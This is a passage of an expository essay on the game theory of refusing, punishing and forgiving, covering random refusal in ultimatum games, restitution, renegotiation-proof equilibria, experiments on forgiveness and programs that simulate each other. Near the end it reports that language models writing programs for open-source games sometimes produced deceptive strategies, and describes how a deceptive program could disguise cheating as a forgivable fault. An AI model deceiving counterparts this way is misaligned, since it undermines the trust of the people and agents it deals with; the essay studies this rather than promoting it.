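*x* = 40 − 0.1 × (60 − *x*)

which makes *x* about 37.8.

| How the two agents respond to the disagreement | First agent | Second agent |
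|---|---|---|
| Firm refusal | $0 | $0 |
| Random refusal of the first agent's proposal | just under $40 | just under $26.70 |
| Nonexploited bargaining with a penalty of 0.1 | $37.80 | $37.80 |
| Armstrong's method | $40 | $40 |

These comparisons assume that both agents have agreed to use the same method. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) examines when each agent would choose such a method for itself. In the paper's example, two AI assistants arrange a meeting for their owners. The first slot is worth 3 to one owner and 1 to the other, the second reverses these values, and the third is worth 1 to each. If each assistant insists on its owner's favourite slot, there is no meeting and both owners get 0.

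The assistants could instead run programs that check whether their demands clash and, if so, switch to the third slot. Neither owner risks a worse deal by allowing this, because 1 is the least that either could get from an efficient outcome. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, players always have a reason to renegotiate at least this far. The proof requires that the programs can read each other and that no player believes its willingness to renegotiate will make the other bargain harder. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton note in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* that Yudkowsky's 2013 procedure provides the same minimum if everyone uses it, but that he didn't prove each player would want to use it.

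The value of this minimum depends on the game. In the cheating game it is 2 for A and 0 for B, which is better for both than −1 each. When two agents divide $100, it is worth nothing, because giving everything to one side is also an efficient outcome. This kind of renegotiation therefore prevents mutual disasters more reliably than it prevents a dispute over money from leaving both sides with nothing.

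### From low offers to threats

In 2024 Mikhail Samin, writing on LessWrong, extended random refusal to threats and other demands. Suppose the other side would get *f* from a fair outcome, *g* if the agent gives in and *d* if it refuses. To make the demand unprofitable, the agent should give in with a probability just below

(*f* − *d*)/(*g* − *d*)

In the ultimatum game, *d* is 0, which gives the earlier formula. The result doesn't depend on the units of the other side's payoffs, so the agent doesn't have to compare those payoffs with its own.

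Samin's example is a game of Chicken in which a fair outcome is worth 2 to each driver, driving straight on is worth 5 if the other swerves, and a crash is worth −100. If the other driver has committed to driving straight on, the agent should swerve with a probability just below 102/105, or about 97%. The other driver then averages slightly less than the 2 they would have got by cooperating. The agent crashes only about 3% of the time, whereas someone who never yields to a committed driver would crash every time.

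The same calculation changes the earlier analysis of blackmail. If a blackmailer demands $1,000 and carrying out the threat would cost her $1,000,000, the victim can deter her by refusing slightly more than one time in 1,001. A victim who is threatened anyway loses about $2,000 on average under this policy, compared with $1,000,000 if she always refuses. Refusing at this rate is better than always paying if fewer than about half of the threats a payer receives would have come anyway, while always refusing is better only if fewer than 0.1% would have.

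This is a large improvement, but it works only if the blackmailer knows the victim's policy very precisely. If she thinks the victim refuses only one time in 2,000, she expects to gain about $500 and will make the threat. If she can predict the random draw, she can wait for a time when the victim will pay.

The victim also needs to know what the blackmailer stands to lose. Yudkowsky made a similar point about sellers in 2013, warning that an agent must account for the other side's alternatives. In the ultimatum game, if a refused proposer could get $3 elsewhere and $5 each were still fair, the responder would have to cut its chance of accepting a $4 offer from five sixths to two thirds. For an agent that knows nothing about the other side's payoffs, Samin recommends refusing outright, which is safe only if few of the threats would have come anyway.

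Samin makes no exception for an opponent that behaves like a stone with "Threat" written on it, because otherwise people would make themselves behave that way. A critic replied that anyone would swerve to avoid a boulder rolling towards their car. Samin agreed, provided that nobody had sent the boulder or shaped it to influence drivers. Similarly, Yudkowsky sees no reason to refuse a field that yields an "unfair" amount of grain. But he says that if somebody designed a robot to refuse anything below $9, a proposer should offer it $9 at most 55% of the time.

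### What the rule takes for granted

Refusing an offer can protect a responder only if the proposer had some idea that the responder might refuse. One critic of *Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game* imagined people playing over the internet under names that change after every game, and asked whether anyone should still refuse an offer of one cent. The reply was that if people accepted such offers, proposers would offer everyone a cent. That is a good reason for responders as a group to refuse, but it is a reason for a particular responder only if the proposer's expectations depend on that responder's reasoning and not just on statistics about past players.

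The rule also depends on what share the responder considers fair. A responder who sincerely believes $9 is fair can accept any lower offer *o* with a probability just below 1/(10 − *o*), which makes $9 the proposer's best offer. As one commenter pointed out, responders could use random refusals to enforce almost any split.

Yudkowsky replies that an agent can't gain by choosing a standard that differs from everyone else's. Suppose everyone else thinks $50 out of $100 is fair and one responder demands $60. Proposers offer her $50, which she accepts with a probability just below 40/50, so she averages about $40. If she regarded $40 as fair, proposers who knew this could offer her $40 and she would accept. She does best by adopting the common standard, which gets her $50. A shared standard is therefore stable once people have it, but a custom of giving proposers $90 would be stable for the same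 reason.

As in a commitment race, the proposer may also refuse to adapt. Suppose it commits to offering $1 because it expects 80% of responders to accept anything. Even if the other 20% follow the rule, it averages 0.8 × $9 + 0.2 × $5 = $8.20. The commitment gains it nothing from the responders who follow the rule, but its profit from the others is enough reason to make it. The responders who follow the rule lose only about 44 cents each on average by doing so. In a contest with higher stakes, the same policy might sometimes lead to war.

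An agent that is confident the other side will back down might decline to take part in the 2013 procedure. It may worry that joining would remove the risk of a damaging conflict and so encourage the other side to demand more. The other side could promise not to raise its demand, but to check this promise, the agent would have to know what the other side would have demanded if the agent had declined. That is hard to verify even with access to the other side's code.

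A proposer who can make repeated offers can exploit a responder who treats each offer separately. The proposer can start with $1, which the responder accepts more than half the time, and raise the offer only after a refusal. Even if the responder accepts nothing below $5 after the first refusal, a proposer who offers $1 and then $5 would average about $7.20 and leave the responder about $2.80. Samin suggests refusing all the opening offers of someone who is likely to return with a better one, and using random refusal only for the final offer. But people also improve their offers for honest reasons, such as discovering that the goods are worth more than they thought, and it is hard to allow for this without rewarding those who open low on purpose.

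The losses also grow as the agents' standards of fairness diverge. If each of two agents thinks it deserves $90 out of $100, the second accepts the first's proposal only about 11% of the time. The first then averages $10 and the second about $1.10, which is hardly better than firm refusal. Such extreme disagreements may be rare when agents are simply dividing money. But a treaty or a merger involves many goods that the two sides value differently, so they have more ways to disagree about what is fair. An agent could try to narrow the gap by revising its standard whenever others refuse its offers, but that would give others a reason to refuse fair offers too.

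## When forgiving is the better policy

A responder that refuses low offers at random can accept most of them and still make them unprofitable. B can likewise punish cheating only some of the time, because the chance of punishment deters A. More generally, a predictable agent should forgive when punishing would harm it more than the extra offences that forgiveness invites. In the basic cheating game, punishing is the better policy if A predicts B well. Fairly small changes to the game can make forgiving better, or make a mixture of the two better than either.

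### Forgiving most of the cheating

B deters A by punishing with any probability *x* above one quarter, so B could forgive almost three quarters of all cheating. This leniency helps B when B can mistake a fair A for a cheat. If neither side ever makes a mistake, it makes no difference, because A doesn't cheat and B never has to punish.

Suppose B has to respond before it knows what the deal will bring, and a fair A looks like a cheat 10% of the time. A mistaken punishment takes 4 from A and 1 from B, as usual. A's average payoffs are

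dealing fairly: 2 − 0.1 × 4*x* = 2 − 0.4*x*

cheating: 3 − 4*x*

Fair dealing is better for A once *x* exceeds 1/3.6, or about 0.28. The threshold is a little higher than one quarter because A can now be punished even when it deals fairly. If B punishes every time it thinks it sees cheating, A and B together lose 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 per game on average. If B punishes only 28% of those times, they lose about 0.14. Both policies deter A, so the harsher one wastes 0.36 per game.

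A bears most of that waste. The milder policy raises A's average from 1.6 to about 1.89, but B's only from 1.9 to 1.97. B might not think that gain justifies switching unless fair As could deal with someone else.

Poor evidence isn't always a reason for leniency. If B mistakes a fair A for a cheat with probability *e*, and overlooks real cheating with probability *m*, then *x* has to exceed

1/(4 × (1 − *e* − *m*))

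With both error rates at 10%, B has to punish about 31% of the cheating it thinks it sees to deter A. As the evidence gets worse, B has to punish more often. Once the two error rates add up to more than 75%, even punishing every time can't deter A, so B should forgive everything.

Partial forgiveness also reduces B's losses from A's mistakes. If A wrongly takes B for a forgiver, A will cheat, and B will lose its share. If B always punishes, it loses 1 more unit by doing so, but if it punishes only 28% of the time, that additional loss averages 0.28. A's forecasts then need to be right only about 53% of the time, rather than 60%, for B to do better than it would by always forgiving.

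But B can't safely set *x* just above the threshold. If A estimates *x* at 0.2, it will cheat, and if cheating brought A 3.5 instead of 3, *x* would have to exceed about 0.42. B can leave a margin for such errors with little loss, since the pair loses only another 0.05 per game when *x* rises by 0.1. As with random refusal, A must also be unable to foresee the draw.

### Offenders who don't respond to predictions

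Now suppose B's evidence is perfect, but a share *u* of As would cheat whatever B planned. The rest predict B perfectly. Every A cheats a B that always forgives, so this B gets 0. A B that always punishes gets 2 from each responsive A and −1 from each of the others, an average of

2 × (1 − *u*) − *u* = 2 − 3*u*

Always punishing is therefore better than forgiving while *u* is below two thirds. If B punishes just over a quarter of the time, it loses only about a quarter of a unit on average for each unresponsive A, and this policy is better than forgiving until *u* reaches about eight ninths. So when B can't tell the two kinds of A apart, occasional punishment can be worthwhile even if so many are unresponsive that always punishing would be worse than forgiving.

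If B can tell responsive agents from unresponsive ones and spares the latter, its average rises from 0.5 to 1 when half the population is unresponsive. But, as with the marked As, responsive agents then have a reason to qualify for the exemption.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, gives an example in the online essay *Random thoughts on game theory*. Friends at a party draw lots to decide who will stay sober and drive them home, but the chosen driver drinks anyway. Punishing him that night seems pointless because he won't remember it in the morning, but he may have drunk because he expected them to see no point in punishing him. Habryka also considers the case in which the friends will never see the driver again. Every answer Habryka could think of seemed to leave him open to exploitation.

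Treating the decision to drink as the offence can deal with part of this problem. The driver was sober when he made that decision and could still respond to what he expected his friends to do. An updateless agent would therefore have a reason to punish him, even though he is now too drunk to care, provided that his choice depended on his prediction of its policy. It would have no such reason if somebody had spiked his drink.

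The danger also depends on how much A loses by acquiring the excuse. Suppose making itself unresponsive lowers A's payoff by *k*, and B forgives every unresponsive A. Cheating then brings A 3 − *k*, so A does better to stay responsive and deal fairly if *k* is more than 1. If *k* is smaller, B can still make fair dealing the better choice by punishing excused As with a probability above (1 − *k*)/4. With *k* at 0.6, any probability above one in ten is enough.

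A reply to Habryka describes a prospective housemate who did several thousand dollars' worth of damage to a house and seemed so unstable that the residents were afraid to punish him. His apparent instability spared him punishment, but it also lost him the chance to join a network of friends who helped one another find jobs and homes. The writer concluded that seeming insane is a worthwhile way to avoid punishment only for people who really can't function in society. That is plausible where people have reputations, but strangers who meet only once may lose nothing by pretending.

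Even then, B can tolerate a good deal of pretence. If a responsive A pretends to be unresponsive and fools B with probability *z*, it faces punishment with probability 1 − *z*, which deters it as long as *z* is below three quarters. This assumes that A can't tell beforehand whether the pretence will work. A skilled pretender who knows that it will isn't deterred. One commenter in an online discussion of criminal justice had this worry about courts, where a defendant with a good lawyer might get therapy while an ordinary person gets a harsh sentence for the same act.

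### Restitution

Punishment in the cheating game destroys 5 units of value. B could instead require A to make up for the harm. Suppose A can transfer part of its gain to B after cheating.

| What happens | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A deals fairly | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| A cheats and B forgives | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| A cheats and repays 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| A cheats and B punishes | −1 | −1 | −2 |

If A repays 2, B is as well off as a fair deal would have left it, and A keeps 1, less than it would have got by dealing fairly. The repayment therefore both repairs the harm and deters the offence. Any repayment above 1 would deter A, but one below 2 would leave B worse off than a fair deal would have.

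*Incorporating Justice Theory into Decision Theory*, an online essay, recommends this approach instead of looking for ways to hurt the offender. It treats a wrong as creating a limited debt. Full repayment is enough to deter A because B loses more from the cheating than A gains. Some harmful acts produce a net gain, however. In the essay's example, someone can make $100,000 by imposing a $20,000 loss on another person. The proposed debt is based on what the other person would have accepted in advance. The first person repays the $20,000 and splits the remaining $80,000, leaving each $40,000 ahead. The rule isn't meant to prevent such acts, since both people benefit once the debt is paid.

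Commenters on the essay objected that some kinds of harm can't be repaired, and that thieves who are rarely caught need to lose more than they stole. The second objection applies to the cheating game. If B detects cheating with probability *d*, a repayment deters A only if it is larger than 1/*d*. Repaying 2 is enough if B catches cheating more than half the time. If B catches it less than a third of the time, even taking all 3 units won't deter A. Punishment, which takes 4 from A, works if B catches cheating more than a quarter of the time.

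Restitution also needs enforcement. B can threaten to punish an A that refuses to pay, and an A that believes the threat will pay, since paying leaves it with 1 and being punished leaves it with −1. But an A that expected punishment wouldn't normally have cheated. If it cheated because it thought B would forgive, it will also expect no punishment for refusing to pay, unless the demand convinces it otherwise. Suppose A's forecasts are right 90% of the time, and half of the As that mistakenly cheat a punisher pay when the punisher demands repayment. B's average payoff then rises from 1.7 to 1.85.

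When B mistakenly accuses a fair A, repayment has an advantage over punishment because it moves 2 units from A to B without destroying anything. At an error rate of 10%, fair dealing is worth 1.8 to A and cheating is worth 1, so A still deals fairly and the total stays at 4. But B now gains 2 from each false accusation, which gives it a motive to accuse an innocent A. It has no such motive when it punishes, because punishing leaves it 1 worse off. A fine paid to somebody else would remove the temptation, but it wouldn't compensate B when A really had cheated.

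The two sides also need to agree on what counts as a debt. In the essay, Bob doesn't owe Alice anything just because she dislikes his haircut, and boundaries between people determine whose decision it was. A commenter pointed out that a business that loses customers to a better competitor suffers a real loss, yet few people think the competitor owes it compensation. Deciding which losses count requires a default, just as telling threats from offers does.

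### A pardon that both sides prefer

Once A has cheated, both sides do better if B forgives than if B punishes. If they can talk, A can propose that they overlook the cheating, and B gains by agreeing. A can foresee this agreement before it cheats, so it has no reason to fear B's plan to punish, however sincere, and B can be left with no protection against cheating.

Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, studied this problem in games that the same two players repeat indefinitely. The players can sustain cooperation by threatening to defect forever after anyone cheats. This threat satisfies subgame perfection, because neither player gains by being the only one to return to cooperation. But both would gain by returning together. Farrell and Maskin argue that if the players believed they could cooperate in the first place, it is hard to see why they would give up cooperation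 over one offence.

They therefore propose a stricter test. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is *weakly renegotiation-proof* if it never prescribes a course that is strictly worse for both players than one it prescribes after a different history. What happens can still depend on history, or no threat would ever work. The equilibrium can prescribe an outcome that one player prefers after some histories and an outcome that the other prefers after others.

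To pass the test, a punishment must not hurt the punisher. Let *v*₁ and *v*₂ be what the players normally get on average. To deter player 1, there must be a pair of moves, one for each player, with these two properties:

1. Player 1 gets less than *v*₁, even if he makes his best possible reply to player 2's move instead of accepting the punishment.
2. Player 2 gets at least *v*₂.

A similar pair must exist for deterring player 2. According to Farrell and Maskin's main theorem, players who care enough about the future can then sustain *v*₁ and *v*₂. The second property removes the victim's incentive to pardon the offender, because the victim would lose by doing so.

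In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets −1. After an offence, the offender can do penance by cooperating for a round while the victim defects. The victim gets 3 in that round instead of the usual 2, so she has no incentive to skip it. The offender gets −1 instead of 2, a loss of 3, which outweighs the 1 he gained by cheating. If he refuses, the penance starts again in the next round.

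With one round of penance, cooperation is stable if the chance of another round is at least one third. Above that figure, a player doesn't gain by cheating, and an offender does better to accept the penance than to keep putting it off. Threatening permanent mutual defection requires the same chance, so in this game the players can replace endless punishment with a single round of partial restitution and lose nothing. Farrell and Maskin report that van Damme proved the general result for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A review of his paper, *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1989), notes the oddity that the victim often carries out the usual punishments only because the offender would otherwise punish her for being lenient.

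When two firms compete by setting prices, however, a price low enough to hurt the offender also reduces the punisher's profit. Farrell and Maskin calculate that such firms can sustain a full monopoly only if each gets almost a third of the profits. In a variant of stone-paper-scissors, renegotiation rules out cooperation. In *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019) found a mistake in the proof of Farrell and Maskin's main theorem and repaired it under slightly stronger conditions. The penance example doesn't depend on that proof because readers can check its payoffs directly.

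In the cheating game, B's punishment fails the test because B loses 1 by carrying it out. Repayment of 2 passes because B would lose 2 by waiving it. A pardon can also preserve deterrence if A has to pay for it. Suppose A and B bargain as equals over the 3 units that remain if B forgives, and each expects −1 if the talks fail. They would settle on 1.5 each, so A would have done better by dealing fairly. But the pardon deters A only if A believes that B would punish if they couldn't agree. If A knows that B would forgive anyway, A has no reason to pay.

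The test assumes that both players look only at what they can still gain. An updateless B instead treats "accept a pardon after being cheated" as part of the policy that A was predicting, so it refuses pardons often enough to deter A. It can still grant nearly three quarters of them, by the same calculation as before. It can also grant a free pardon to anyone whose offence didn't depend on expecting one, such as an A that misread the terms of the deal.

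An agent can resist a pardon without being updateless. *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* treats renegotiation as something that happens only if a player proposes it. The players can deter the proposal by following it with play that harms whoever made it and rewards whoever refused it. This doesn't work in the cheating game, because there is no later play in which to deliver the harm and the reward.

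### Forgiving errors in repeated games

In everyday life, people who have wronged each other often do have a future together. McCullough, Kurzban and Tabak (2013), in *Cognitive systems for revenge and forgiveness*, propose that people evolved a capacity for revenge because it deterred others from harming them, and a capacity for forgiveness because it preserved valuable relationships. On this view, a victim's readiness to forgive depends on how likely the offender is to exploit her again and how much the relationship is worth. It also depends on whether the harm was intended, because accidental harm is no evidence of how much the offender cares about her welfare.

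The simplest strategy for punishing and forgiving in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is *tit-for-tat*, which cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move. It forgives as soon as the other player cooperates, but it handles accidents badly. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, they take turns retaliating until another accident interrupts them. If accidents reverse one move in eight, two tit-for-tat players will cooperate only half the time over a long game.

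The biologist Martin Nowak and the mathematician Karl Sigmund studied *generous tit-for-tat*, a milder version of tit-for-tat that cooperates after the other player cooperates but forgives a defection with some fixed probability *g*. In their 1992 simulations of evolving populations, tit-for-tat first reduced the number of defectors, and a more generous strategy then replaced it.

There is a limit to how generous the strategy can be. Suppose that cooperating costs a player *c* and gives the other player *b*, that the game continues after each round with probability δ, and that accidents reverse each move with probability *E*. Defecting against generous tit-for-tat is unprofitable as long as

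*g* < 1 − *c*/(δ × (1 − 2*E*) × *b*)

If δ is 7/8, *E* is 1/8 and the benefit is four times the cost, *g* can be as high as 0.62. If both players forgive 60% of defections, they cooperate about 82% of the time in a long game, close to the 87.5% they would reach if both always meant to cooperate. When the benefit is only twice the cost, they can forgive at most 24% of defections. When it is one and a half times the cost, even tit-for-tat with no generosity can't deter defection.

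Those figures come from an experiment with people, reported in Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012). At a Harvard laboratory, 384 volunteers played repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas for money. After each round the game had a 7/8 chance of continuing, and in the main treatments the computer reversed one intended move in eight. Players were told when the computer had reversed their own move, but they saw the other player's final move without knowing whether it was intended. The benefit of cooperation was 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 4 times the cost, depending on the treatment.

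Players cooperated in 32% of rounds when the ratio was 1.5, which is too low for any cooperative equilibrium, and in 49% to 61% at the three higher ratios. Fudenberg and colleagues distinguish *leniency*, not retaliating for a first defection, from *forgiveness* in a narrower sense, returning to cooperation after retaliating. At the three higher ratios, players let a first defection pass about two thirds of the time. They returned to cooperation in 18% of the relevant rounds when the ratio was 2, and in about a third when it was 2.5 or 4.

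To see whether errors made people more forgiving, the experimenters also ran the treatment with the highest ratio at lower error rates.

| Chance that the computer reverses a move | None | 1 in 16 | 1 in 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players let a first defection pass | 42% | 77% | 66% |
| Players returned to cooperation after retaliating | 19% | 47% | 32% |
| Players cooperated, all rounds | 78% | 82% | 59% |

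Players were more lenient and more forgiving when a defection might have been an accident, and many of them later gave this as their reason. However, leniency was higher at the lower of the two error rates, which surprised the experimenters, and the difference between no errors and an error rate of one in eight was only marginally significant. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the study, which succeeded.

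Fudenberg and colleagues estimated people's strategies from their pattern of play and concluded that most of their leniency came from remembering earlier rounds, rather than from chance as in generous tit-for-tat. Many players waited for two or three defections in a row before retaliating. This protects innocent partners well, because two accidents in a row are rare. But a partner who alternates between defecting and cooperating can exploit a player who waits for two consecutive defections, and will hardly ever provoke retaliation.

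Even so, cooperative strategies earned more than uncooperative ones whenever the game had a cooperative equilibrium. The players also divided money with strangers at the end of each session and answered questions about their attitudes. From this, the experimenters concluded that strategy explained leniency and forgiveness better than kindness did. This is good evidence that forgiving is beneficial when people will meet again and sometimes make mistakes. If B will never meet A again, forgiving can't benefit B in later rounds, so B's reasons for forgiving have to come from A's forecasts.

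### Programs that simulate each other

A result by the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld about single games between programs that can read each other's code connects the two situations. The crudest cooperative program cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that this is extremely fragile. If somebody writes the same program slightly differently, the two versions will defect against each other.

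Oesterheld's program runs the other program and copies what it does. Two programs that always did this would simulate each other forever, so with a small probability ε his program skips the simulation and cooperates. The chain of nested simulations therefore eventually reaches a program that cooperates without simulating. The program that was simulating it copies that cooperation, as does each program above it, up to the real game. With ε at 0.1, the chain contains nine simulations on average.

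This chain works like a repeated game. The innermost program makes the opening move, each later one responds to the move before it, and the move in the real game is the last. The probability of another simulation, 1 − ε, replaces the probability of another round. Copying the simulated opponent corresponds to tit-for-tat, and a program that sometimes cooperates after seeing a simulated defection corresponds to generous tit-for-tat. Oesterheld proved in 2019 that the correspondence holds for strategies that depend only on the other player's last move.

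The limits on forgiveness therefore also apply to a game played only once. In the version of the cheating game where both sides choose at the same time, each gets 2 if both deal fairly and 1 if both cheat; if only one cheats, the cheater gets 3 and the other gets 0. With ε at 0.1, a program that always cheats averages 1.2 against Oesterheld's program, while one that deals fairly gets 2. If Oesterheld's program forgave simulated cheating with probability *g*, the cheating program would average 1 + 2 × (0.1 + 0.9*g*), so Oesterheld's program could forgive up to 44% of the time and still deter cheating.

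Forgiveness also helps here for the same reason as in the experiment. Suppose a fault makes each program cheat 1% of the time when it should deal fairly. One fault deep in the chain can cause cheating in every later simulation and in the real game. Without forgiveness, each program deals fairly 91% of the time, or about 50% if ε is 0.01, which makes the chains longer. If the programs forgive 40% of simulated cheating, they deal fairly about 98% of the time in either case.

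When such a program cheats in response to a simulated offence, it gains nothing from later rounds, because there are none. Its response matters only because the other side could read it in advance. Even a causal decision theorist can accept this, since the players choose binding programs before the game. The correspondence doesn't settle whether an agent without a binding program should carry out the same response.

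Programs also have to recognise cooperative opponents that use a different method of prediction. Some programs use proofs instead of simulations and cooperate only if they can prove that the other program will. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that a proof-based program and a simulation-based one can cooperate in equilibrium. Simulation has the practical advantage that a program can run opponents, such as large neural networks, even when it can't prove anything about them.

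With three players, it is harder to know whom to punish. If each program simulates both of the others, the simulations multiply and may never end. If a program simulates only one other player and sees it defect, it can't tell whether that player is offending or punishing the third for an earlier offence. Cooper and colleagues solve this by having each program first draw its position in the imaginary repeated game, then run the others as if they were at earlier positions. When the programs share a source of random numbers, they can examine the whole history of simulated moves, so they could wait for a second offence before retaliating, as many of the Harvard players did. Without shared random numbers, programs that rely on simulation can't achieve every outcome that programs reading each other's code can in principle sustain.

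Language models can now write programs for such games. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well leading models predict and classify the strategies in other programs. They also had the models write programs to play against each other in pairs and in evolving populations. Over repeated games, the models adapted their programs to their opponents' programs. Some of the resulting strategies were cooperative, some maximised their own payoff, and some were deceptive.

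A deceptive program that can read its opponent's code can see which faults the opponent forgives and disguise its cheating as one of them. If the forgiving program overlooks less than the limit, the disguised cheating isn't profitable on average. A program that forgives everything it classifies as an accident lacks this protection, so it has to be better at recognising accidents than its opponent is at faking them.

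## Whether the power to punish makes everyone worse off

Even a B that forgives most offences needs the power to punish the rest. In a 2023 online dialogue, the researcher Jessica Taylor objected that this power, which has so far looked like an advantage to B, might leave everyone worse off. One of her characters proposes that if humanity succeeds in building a very capable AI that shares its goals, people who made that success less likely should be punished for "cosmic crimes". The other answers that punishing means deliberately making another agent's outcome worse, and that agents who do this can trap themselves in terrible equilibria.

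### What the folk theorem allows

The objection rests on the folk theorem for repeated games, an older relative of the one for programs that read each other's code. As *Explaining “Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems”* recounts, game theorists knew such results in the 1950s but didn't write them up until the 1970s. Suppose the same players repeat a game forever and are perfectly patient, so a gain today is worth no more to them than the same gain later. They can then sustain any average payoffs that meet two conditions:

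1. Some mixture of the game's outcomes produces those payoffs.
2. Each player gets more than its guarantee, which is the most it can secure when the others do everything they can to hold it down, even at a loss to themselves.

The players follow whatever course yields those payoffs, and if anyone departs from it, the others hold that player down to its guarantee.

In the version of the cheating game where both sides choose at once, each gets 2 if both deal fairly and 1 if both cheat. A player can guarantee at least 1 by always cheating, and patient players can sustain fair dealing by threatening to cheat forever if the other ever cheats. Now suppose either side can pay 1 after each round to take 4 from the other. A player whose opponent cheats and punishes in every round can get no more than 1 − 4 = −3, so the most a player can guarantee falls to −3. The two could now get stuck always cheating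 and punishing each other in three rounds out of four. Each would average −2.75 per round, and a player who stopped punishing would face punishment in every round and get −3.

So in this game, costly punishment makes worse equilibria possible but no better ones, since fair dealing was stable without it. Taylor's second character concludes that punishment is useless, but that doesn't follow for players who meet only once. In the original cheating game, B's power to punish lowers A's guarantee from 3 to 2, and because a lower guarantee allows more outcomes, both better and worse, fair dealing becomes possible between agents that predict each other.

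### A hundred prisoners with dials

Taylor's main example shows how bad these outcomes can be. Each of 100 prisoners has a dial that runs from 30 to 100, and the temperature in degrees Celsius is the average of all the dials. Everyone dislikes heat, so each prisoner would be better off choosing 30 in any single round. Yet they all choose 99. Their bodies repair themselves, so they suffer without dying.

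Each prisoner chooses the target, which starts at 99. If anyone chooses less than the target, the target for the next round is 100, and otherwise it is 99. A prisoner who chooses 30 while the rest choose 99 lowers the temperature to 98.31, a relief of 0.69 degrees. In the next round everybody chooses 100, which is 1 degree hotter than usual, so he loses 0.31 degrees overall. If he chooses 30 every time, he gets one round at 98.31 and then 99.3 forever. He can't get below 99.3 while the others choose 100, and 99 is cooler than that, so the folk theorem allows an equilibrium at 99.

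*Explaining "Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems"* simplifies the rule by having everyone choose 100 forever after one deviation. A commenter noted that this version isn't subgame-perfect. Once the permanent punishment has begun, nobody has a reason to join in, because choosing 30 brings no further penalty. This criticism doesn't apply to Taylor's one-round punishment. A prisoner who chooses 30 during the punishment round lowers that round's temperature by 0.7 degrees, but the next round is then at 100 instead of 99. Taylor's version still fails Farrell and Maskin's stricter test, since everyone would prefer to skip the punishment.

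The arrangement is also fragile. *Milder temperature makes a hell stable* supposes that one prisoner sets his dial to 30 and ignores everybody else. The target is then always 100, so the others face no further punishment for lowering their own dials. Each of them can cool the room by choosing 30 too, and soon they all do.

The same post describes a milder arrangement that still works when some prisoners are stubborn. The target starts at 99 − *m*, where *m* is the number of stubborn prisoners it allows for, and each prisoner who departs from the target raises the next one by 1, up to 100. If *m* is 10 and ten prisoners always choose 30, the other 90 choose 99 and the room is at 92.1 degrees. If an eleventh joined them, the rest would choose 100 and the room would warm to 92.3, so he has no reason to join. This works only up to about 30 stubborn prisoners. With 70 people left to punish, raising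 their dials by 1 adds 0.7 degrees, which is no more than one prisoner takes away by lowering his dial from 100 to 30.

It isn't clear why anyone would adopt such a rule. One commenter ran a simulation in which agents chose among four strategies and tended to switch to those that had earned more. In all ten runs, everyone ended up choosing 30. But the agents started with random strategies, so the simulation doesn't show how quickly they would move away from 99 if they all started there. Others pointed out that prisoners who could talk would soon agree to turn their dials down. A bad rule might survive if it had once been useful, for example because the prison used to be freezing, and if people punished anyone who questioned it.

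Another commenter made the trap harder to escape by letting prisoners hurt one particular person a lot at a small loss to themselves. They could then punish anyone who turned down his dial, anyone who failed to punish that person, and so on. The commenter observed that real societies enforce norms in much the same way, but that these norms mostly benefit people. The folk theorem gives no reason to expect one kind of norm over the other, since it allows an equilibrium at 31 degrees as readily as one at 99.

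People sometimes enforce harmful norms. In *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017) put students in groups of four for 20 rounds. In each round, a student could give up to 20 units to the group. In one version, each unit given returned 0.2 to each member, so the group lost a fifth of every contribution. Without punishment, students gave 0.7 units per round on average. When they could pay 1 unit to take 3 from someone else, they gave 3.4, and low contributors received most of the punishment. The extra giving lost each student 10.8 units on average over the experiment, before counting the penalties.

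In a follow-up, more than half of the participants rated giving nothing as very inappropriate, even though it was best for everyone. The students who punished mostly said they did so for fairness or to raise contributions. They probably brought a norm of sharing from ordinary life, where it usually helps, into a game where it did harm. The loss was small compared with the 600 units each student received, but the experiment supports Taylor's worry better than the prison example does, because nobody designed the bad norm.

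### Withholding and harming

Taylor's second character doesn't object to tit-for-tat, which only withholds cooperation from someone who has defected. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player does better by defecting anyway, so retaliating this way needn't mean choosing a loss to hurt someone.

Withholding cooperation can be an effective punishment. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) matched people with either a generous partner or an extortioner, whose strategy claimed an excessive share of the gains from cooperation. The extortioners earned more than every person they played against, but less than the generous partners. People refused to cooperate fully with the extortioners, which lowered their own earnings and the extortioners' even more.

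In the cheating game, B can punish A only by harming it, because B has nothing left to withhold once A has cheated. If B could instead cancel the deal and leave both with 0, an A that expected this would deal fairly, since 2 is more than 0. B would lose nothing by cancelling after being cheated. If A predicts correctly with probability *p*, cancelling gives B an average of 2*p*, compared with 2 − 2*p* for forgiving. Cancelling is therefore better when *p* is above 0.5, whereas punishing is better only when *p* is above 0.6. Cancelling also can't leave A with less than it would have had without meeting B, so agents limited to this sanction can't build anything like the prison.

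Yudkowsky has proposed a rule that would forbid more than this. *Incorporating Justice Theory into Decision Theory* quotes him as saying that people are doing it wrong if they calculate how to "pessimize a utility function", or make another agent's outcome as bad as possible, or if they think about how much something might hurt somebody for any purpose other than to avoid hurting them.

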